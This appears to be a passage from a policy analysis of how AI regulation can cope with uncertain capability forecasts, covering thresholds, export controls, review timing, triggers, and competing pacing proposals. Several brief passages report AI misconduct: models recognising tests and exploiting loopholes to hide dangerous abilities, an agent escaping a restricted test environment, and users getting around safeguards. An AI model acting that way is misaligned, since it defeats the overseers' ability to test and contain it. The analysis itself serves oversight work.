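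The rules for companies that adapt other developers' models leave a similar gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company could make an open-weight model much better at reasoning with far less compute than that.

Neither threshold counts the compute a user applies when running a finished model. A wealthy user could therefore use a model below a threshold to get results that others would expect only from a model well above it.

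Time affects financial tests differently from compute thresholds. The $100 million cost test in New York's original bill would have slowly become more selective. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost $300 million in 2024, falling chip prices would bring it down to $100 million in 2027. After that, some models above the compute threshold would have cost too little to be covered. California's revenue test will cover more companies as the industry grows, but a well-funded start-up could train a very large model before it has sold anything. The start-up's main duties under the law would begin only in the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

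These problems are partly failures of forecasting, but none of them should have surprised the Act's drafters. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons to revise the threshold, so they knew how the threshold would become outdated. They could not know how quickly this would happen, and they left the timing of any revision to the Commission's judgement.

### A voluntary framework, then export controls

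In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. It called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any requirement for a licence. Within days, Heath (2026) argued in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that the order rested on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examines the order and what followed it.

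On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released its model Fable 5. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes what happened next, based on interviews with officials. Anthropic had assured the government that the model was safe. On Thursday Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic, told the White House that users might be able to get around the model's safeguards. A person familiar with the discussions said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

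Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. When that failed, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on 12 June, barring foreign nationals from using Fable and a second model, Mythos. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones. It restored them on 1 July.

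Officials and critics disagreed about who was at fault. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Cybersecurity executives asked the administration to lift the directive because they thought it could help US adversaries (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026). Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, called the controls unprecedented (*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, 2026).

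OpenAI was also affected, and initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 later that month at the government's request. By then, critics were objecting to an abrupt change of policy towards both companies, according to *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026).

A perfect forecast of AI capabilities would probably have made little difference. Officials had already recognised that new models could threaten security, which was why they sought access before release. But they had no agreed procedure for handling a weakness found two days after release. A published rule could have specified how serious a weakness had to be to require action, who would verify it, how long the company had to repair it, and what would happen if it missed that deadline. Hendrix (2026), in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, likewise took the episode as evidence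 that the United States needed a more stable regulatory system.

The episode also shows that fast government action can be hard to predict. The government acted three days after the model's release, much faster than any of the legislatures could have. But it used a power designed for controlling exports, which developers could not have predicted from the framework. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered. A company planning its next release therefore could not tell what level of capability would lead the government to intervene.

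### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

One rule in Anthropic's voluntary safety policy depends even more directly on forecasting. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), lists abilities that should lead to stronger safeguards. One is automated AI research, which could speed up progress so much that all the other dangers arrive sooner.

A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

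- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI;
- it is plausible that automation of research accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power;
- continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In the policy's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice the rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

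Anthropic has had to revise this rule several times. The first version of its policy, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI research. The company added one in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025, separating the ability to do entry-level research from the ability to accelerate progress dramatically. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, then changed the definition in April and again on 8 July. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly increased the rate of progress but other factors slowed it by the same amount, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

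Some earlier parts of Anthropic's policy rested on assumptions about progress that turned out to be wrong. The company had planned to group abilities into numbered levels and to design the tests for each new level before its models reached it. It dropped this plan in 2025 because abilities did not arrive in such groups. It had also required a fixed safety margin between a model's tested ability and the danger level, but concluded that the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the margin should be. It changed both rules, which it could do in months because no legislature was involved.

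The biggest change, in February 2026, had more to do with competition. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to keep the risks of its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. The company now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Critics could reply that a company can always point to a competitor to justify continuing, and no forecast of capabilities would resolve that disagreement.

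The first serious test of the threshold came in the second half of 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic still put the acceleration below a factor of two, while METR thought that the models of 15 July might already have crossed the threshold. But according to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it by then.

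Zinner also traces how Anthropic's position changed in the documents for its planned share sale. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings three days later, and Cotra wrote the next day that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

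A document issued the day before had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, had not met the threshold, though Anthropic called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about the direction of the company's research.

If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic recognised it almost four months late. The evidence does not show whether they had, because a threshold of exactly two lies well inside the interval around METR's main estimate. Even perfect benchmark data would not establish the cause, since extra computing power for experiments may explain part of the acceleration. The main problem was therefore measurement. METR had already objected that Anthropic's February 2026 report overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

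Letting the company act on its forecasts was a sensible response. Benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has taken place, so a rule based on those scores will always be late. But outsiders cannot check a decision based on forecasts they cannot see, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's published assessment. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models, the size of the expected acceleration or its timing.

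Meeting the threshold also has limited consequences. Anthropic plans to keep and analyse detailed records of its AI development, do ambitious security research, and test its models' behaviour more systematically. If its risk reports leave out important information, it must have someone outside the company review them. The policy would require it to delay development only in certain circumstances, such as when it had a clear lead over every competitor and could not yet make a strong argument that the risk was contained. Even if Anthropic had recognised the acceleration in July, the policy would not necessarily have slowed development.

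## Designing rules and timing their review when the trend is uncertain

A rule for future AI models rests on a forecast, even an unwritten one, because models keep changing before the rule takes effect. Drafters cannot remove the uncertainty in that forecast, but they can limit the damage if it is wrong. How far they can limit it depends partly on how much can change before anyone can correct the rule.

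### Growth during the lead time

The lead time is the period from drafting a rule to the day it binds anyone. If a measured quantity doubles every D months, then over a lead time of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

The table gives this factor for three doubling times, all from METR's measurements of time horizons. The doubling times differ because they are based on different models and tasks.

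| Lead time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8× | 2.6× | 3.2× |
| 18 months | 5.9× | 18× | 32× |
| 36 months | 35× | 330× | 1,000× |

The two faster doubling times are only three weeks apart, but over three years the shorter one gives about three times as much growth. Halving the lead time from 36 months to 18 makes a bigger difference, cutting growth at the fastest rate from 1,000-fold to 32-fold. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

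Risk may not grow in proportion to measured capability. Suppose a certain cyberattack would take an expert 160 hours. If models' time horizon grows from one minute to 16 hours, almost a thousandfold, the risk of that attack may hardly change, but the next tenfold increase could raise it sharply. Other dangers also depend on things besides what models can do. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon, for example, also needs materials and a laboratory.

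Drafters may therefore learn more by asking how long it will take to reach a particular level. If the horizon is now h and the level of concern is H, the time left is

D × log₂(H/h)

Going from 10 hours to 160 takes four doublings, or 14 months at the fastest rate in the table and 28 months at the slowest.

### How often to review a rule

The same formula, turned round, gives a review interval. If a government is willing to let the measured quantity grow by at most a factor of k between reviews, the interval should be

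D × log₂ k

| Growth allowed between reviews | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 14 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 10× | 23 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 100× | 47 months | 29 months | 24 months |

When the doubling time is uncertain, the shorter estimate is the safer basis for scheduling a review, because reviewing too late is a worse mistake than reviewing too early. A government that allows tenfold growth between reviews and assumes a seven-month doubling time will schedule a review after 23 months. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months, the quantity it is tracking will have grown 88-fold by then. If the government instead assumes 3.6 months and the true doubling time is seven, it will hold the review after 12 months, when the quantity has grown only 3.3-fold, and will have wasted little more than some officials' time.

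A review also changes nothing until the revised rule takes effect. If revision takes r months, the interval can be at most D × log₂ k − r. Suppose an agency needs six months to prepare a new threshold and must then give a parliament three months to object. At the fastest rate, with tenfold growth allowed, it would have to start the next review within three months of the last revision taking effect. If the revision needs a new law and takes two years, the quantity grows 100-fold in that time. No review schedule could keep growth below tenfold, so the government would need a faster procedure or a rule that depends less on the quantity.

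### Acting early, waiting, or paying for information

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling any new technology. Early on, control is easy, but people don't yet know what harm the technology will do. By the time they know, businesses and users depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended favoring decisions that are easy to correct.

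The closely related "evidence dilemma" described by Bengio and colleagues puts more weight on the risk of acting too soon, since a bad early rule can become entrenched just as a technology can. But waiting may not bring the missing evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

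A small example shows what the choice depends on. All its numbers are illustrative. A government thinks there is a 30% chance that a dangerous ability will appear within two years, and it has three options:

- act now, at a cost of 10, which limits the harm to 10 if the ability appears;
- wait, which costs nothing unless the ability appears and does harm of 60;
- pay 1 for a testing programme and act only if it raises an alarm.

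The tests detect the ability 80% of the time if it is coming and raise a false alarm 10% of the time if it is not. Acting after an alarm still costs 10, but the government's later start raises the remaining harm from 10 to 15.

| Option | Average cost if the ability appears | Average cost if it does not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20 | 10 | 13 |
| Wait | 60 | 0 | 18 |
| Pay for tests | 33 | 2 | 11.3 |

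Testing is the cheapest option here, and remains so for any probability between about 7% and 38%. The government should wait if the probability is lower and act at once if it is higher. Two forecasters who put the probability at 10% and 35% could therefore support the same policy.

The result depends heavily on how good the tests are and how quickly the government responds. Acting now becomes the better choice if the tests detect the ability less than 64% of the time, or if the delay raises the remaining harm from 15 to more than 22. So a government that pays for information but needs two years to respond may have wasted its money.

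### Review dates and expiry clauses

A fixed review date requires someone to re-examine a rule on a set day. It gives companies notice, and the review can catch surprises that nobody thought to measure, such as a new way of training models. But it offers little protection if drafters misjudge the pace of AI progress, because the date stays the same however fast models improve. They can reduce that problem by requiring a review on the set date or after a specified event, whichever comes first. The reviewer also needs the power to change the rule, which California's technology department lacks.

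A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. If the forecast behind the rule was too high and the danger never comes, the rule lapses without anyone having to organise its repeal.

An expiry clause can do harm if AI advances faster than forecast, because a divided legislature might let the rule lapse just as models acquire the ability its drafters feared. Companies that expect a rule to lapse may also delay spending on compliance. One compromise is to let the costly duties expire but keep the duty to report test results, so that legislators have evidence when they decide whether to renew the rest.

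### Letting an agency change the threshold

Delegation lets an agency update part of a law without new legislation, as the European Commission can with the compute threshold in the EU AI Act. It suits a number that is right when the law passes but will go out of date at an unknown rate.

Delegating updates to an agency can't fix a law that measures the wrong thing. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's disclosures, adds that these included models that advanced the frontier. A model trained with so little compute falls below the thresholds in California and New York, however capable it is. An agency could lower the threshold, but the law would then also cover many harmless models.

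A law could also lower its own threshold by formula. If better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given ability by e each year, a threshold that starts at T₀ would become

T₀ / e^t

after t years. With e at 3, a threshold of 10²⁶ would fall to about 10²⁵ in two years. With e at 10, it would fall to 10²⁴. The formula works even if officials are slow or under pressure from industry, but it depends on algorithmic efficiency, which forecasters know far less precisely than the growth of compute.

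Frequent rule changes create legal uncertainty for companies that plan a training run months ahead. A government could apply each change only to runs that begin at least 90 days after it publishes the change. At the fastest doubling time, horizons grow about 1.8-fold in that period, but the delay seems reasonable because it lets companies know the rules before they spend money on a run.

### Triggers and if-then commitments

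A trigger is a measured result, agreed in advance, that brings a duty into force or starts a review. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider any assumption of slow progress if AI systems either complete software projects of several weeks by themselves or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

The advantage of a trigger is that nobody has to predict the date. If progress is slow, the duty stays dormant, and if progress is fast, the duty arrives early. Some forecasting remains, however, because putting safeguards in place takes time. If that takes r months, the trigger must sit below the level of concern, at

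H / 2^(r/D)

If the level of concern is 160 hours and preparation takes six months, the trigger should be about 50 hours at the fastest doubling time and 88 hours at the slowest. The government needs to forecast the pace over those six months, which is much easier than forecasting it over three years.

The trigger needs a further margin for measurement error. If a horizon estimate is usually within a factor of two of the truth, halving the trigger makes it rare for a model that has reached the level of concern to go undetected. But the duty then begins about one doubling too soon.

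A trigger can also fail because people disagree about how to measure progress. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. Whether the model met a trigger of 80 hours, or two working weeks, would have depended on the counting method. The law would need to settle how to count such cases beforehand, name the body that takes the measurement, and specify what happens if models become too capable for the test to measure.

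An if-then commitment sets both a condition and the response to it. For example, a company might promise that if a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will not release it until specified safeguards are working. According to Bengio and colleagues, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and most such efforts are still voluntary.

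Deciding the response in advance saves time when a dangerous ability appears, and lets companies and officials argue about the response before they know whose model it will affect. But a company can rewrite its own commitment as its model gets close to meeting the condition. The promised safeguard may also not exist yet, in which case the commitment amounts to a promise to stop. A company that never believed it would have to stop may look for reasons to conclude that its model has not met the condition.

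### Scenarios and standing measurement

In scenario planning, policymakers assess how a rule would perform in several futures without first deciding which is most likely. Sarma and colleagues compare it with defence planning, in which officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan because the consequences would be severe, whatever its exact probability. They think planners need to be flexible, adaptable, and robust to shocks, and that flexibility and adaptability matter most when timelines are short and uncertain.

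A legislative committee could test a draft law against two futures, one in which AI progress stalls and one in which it accelerates. For the first, the committee would look for duties that burden small developers for no benefit. For the second, it would ask who could act within weeks and on what authority. The exercise can work even with very poor estimates of how likely each future is. It fails if everyone involved leaves out the same scenario, or if the committee files the results without funding any preparations.

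Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance is not much help to a minister without an estimate of how much a particular policy would change that chance.

Several of these designs depend on reliable measurements. Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. They recommend bodies outside AI companies that track several indicators continuously, write new test questions every month, and keep some tests secret so that developers cannot train on them. These bodies would help whether earlier forecasts were too high or too low, because they would replace old predictions with recent observations.

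Tracking the pace of AI development requires access to what happens inside companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measurements would be useful early signs of acceleration, but each company could define them differently. A measurement body with legal powers could set common definitions and check the figures.

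Without such powers, a measurement body depends on the companies' goodwill. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its assessment and whether its findings depended on the missing material, but it could not insist on publication. A law could at least guarantee that a regulator sees the unredacted version.

### Amodei's waiting period

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed US legislation that combines these designs. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and broader measures to pace the frontier. Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

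The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to improve the next one. The proposed legal period is 60 to 90 days, according to *AI*, a newsletter article that draws on Reuters reporting (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

A waiting period limits how many times a year one model can help build the next. Even if AI could do the research instantly, a wait of w days would allow a company at most 365/w such rounds a year. The table also shows how much time horizons would grow during the wait if they kept doubling every 110 days.

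| Wait | Maximum rounds a year | Growth in horizons during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 26 | 9% |
| 60 days | 6 | 46% |
| 90 days | 4 | 76% |

This design doesn't require a forecast of when feedback will become strong. If AI contributes little to research, the wait barely slows research, because human researchers carry on with the older models. If AI contributes a great deal, the wait prevents dozens of rounds in a single year. Anthropic's 14 days would be a much weaker limit, since current release cycles are longer than that.

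The wait does not limit how much a company gains in each round, so one very productive round could still take a model past a dangerous level. Companies might also dispute what counts as a new frontier model, and improve an existing one in small steps that each fall short of the definition. Inspectors would have to check how staff use unreleased models, so the speed limit would work much better with embedded evaluators.

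Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. Companies that comply with that law would still be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and strongly agrees with both positions. If Congress underestimated the pace of AI progress, states could respond without waiting for it to act again, although companies might then face several sets of rules.

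The proposal has been poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Its prospects may improve when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, but the White House may still resist, as Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

### Limits measured by perplexity

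OpenAI's leaders have proposed limiting the capability of the models themselves. On 22 November the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a text has N tokens and the model gives the i-th token a probability of pᵢ, then

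log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

This is the loss in scaling laws, and lower is better. If it is computed with natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to this power. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a set of its own internal source code, according to the German report *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026). *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that a later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what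 they will be.

Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. This reverses an if-then commitment by making progress in safety a condition for advancing capability.

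Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a broader case for such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its strongest models after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and it says the pause set it back against its competitors.

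Perplexity has a clear advantage over training compute as a basis for limits because it requires no estimate of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining. If a better algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, the model's perplexity does not change. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone for this reason.

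The proposal leaves out most of what a rule needs. Constantin notes that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if developers later agree on a number and a milestone, but until they do, no one can tell whether the limits would ever stop anyone.

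### Objections to perplexity

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, whose team published the 2020 scaling law, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The most serious problem is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the scores that Kaplan cites from Anthropic's internal capability index.

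| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. So if developers had agreed in 2023 on a perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4, it might have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

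Kaplan also thinks developers could easily evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) makes the same point, noting that a highly capable model need not use the letter Z. Suppose tokens containing that letter make up 0.2% of a text, and a developer trains a model to treat them as almost impossible, with a log-probability of −50. This adds 0.1 to the average loss, which would raise a loss of 0.68 to 0.78. Auditors would spot a trick this crude, but they might miss subtler ones.

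Finally, a cap on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the time gained to find better training methods. Capabilities might then jump once developers agreed to move the limit.

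Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If two models have the same total loss of 900 on a text, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.90 per token, and the one that splits it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.69. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Developers would still need a common text that none of them had used in training, and OpenAI's private code is very unlikely to be suitable.

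Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses, including that nobody knows how low the loss can go. If the floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the remaining avoidable loss. If the floor is 0.30, the same fall removes 17%. Equal steps in perplexity could therefore represent very different amounts of progress.

Kaplan has a competitor's interest in the argument, and the capability scores are Anthropic's own. But Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return and wants to combine loss with measures of capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues similarly think a perplexity limit would do some good, though less than other proposals, and could be part of a larger system. A combined system would be harder to evade, since a trick that raises the loss would not lower the capability score, but it would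 also give companies more measurements to dispute.

The limits would need to apply before release. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's disclosures included three internal models from August, September and November. The November model scored far above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A rule that applied only once a company offered a model to customers would not have covered the November model.

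### Who gains from the rules, and what false alarms cost

Critics suspect that large companies support regulation because it will hurt smaller rivals more, a problem known as regulatory capture. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), a partisan commentary, asks who would benefit most from the proposed rules. A fixed compliance cost does take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of revenue from a company that earns $50 billion and 20% from one that earns $100 million.

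This is a good reason to spare developers far behind the frontier from the expensive duties. It's a weaker argument against a waiting period, which most burdens whoever has the best new model. A company's motives are a reason for legislators to get their measurements and draft text from someone else, though they don't determine whether its proposal would work.

False alarms are another problem, and they are likely when dangerous models are rare. Suppose one model in 20 has a dangerous ability, and a test detects it 90% of the time but also wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. Only about a third of the flagged models would be dangerous. If every alarm blocked a release for months, the public would often be denied a useful product, perhaps one that helps defenders repair security flaws, for no gain in safety. A sensible rule would start with a less disruptive step, such as a second test or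 a limited release, and require stricter measures only after confirmation.

Rules adopted too early can also remain in force after the reasons for them have gone. Officials administer them, consultants sell advice on them, and companies that have paid to comply may not want newcomers to avoid the same expense. Expiry clauses help, as does starting with duties that produce information, because a reporting duty that proves unnecessary is easier to repeal than a licensing system.

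### Rules that need no capability forecast

Some legislators may prefer to regulate what people do with AI so that they don't have to forecast its capabilities. A law can forbid fraud or breaking into a computer network whatever tool the offender uses. A health regulator can set a maximum error rate for diagnostic software and apply it to a model from 2026 and one from 2030. These rules don't become outdated when training methods change, and they place no burden on a developer whose model nobody uses for anything risky.

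Liability similarly gives companies a reason to watch for dangers that legislators never foresaw, because they have to pay for the harm they carelessly cause. Amodei wants to keep liability but thinks it is insufficient without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees because companies' incentives don't line up with the public's. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, it can't pay for most of the damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the worst accidents.

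Rules on use also come too late for some harms. A model can escape its developer's control or be stolen before the developer has sold it to anyone. A ban on using models to design pathogens will not deter a criminal who intends to do so. A government can rely mainly on rules about use and liability for hiring software, medical devices and consumer fraud, where it loses little by ignoring capability forecasts. It needs triggers and outside measurement mainly for the few abilities that could do great harm before a court or regulator could respond.
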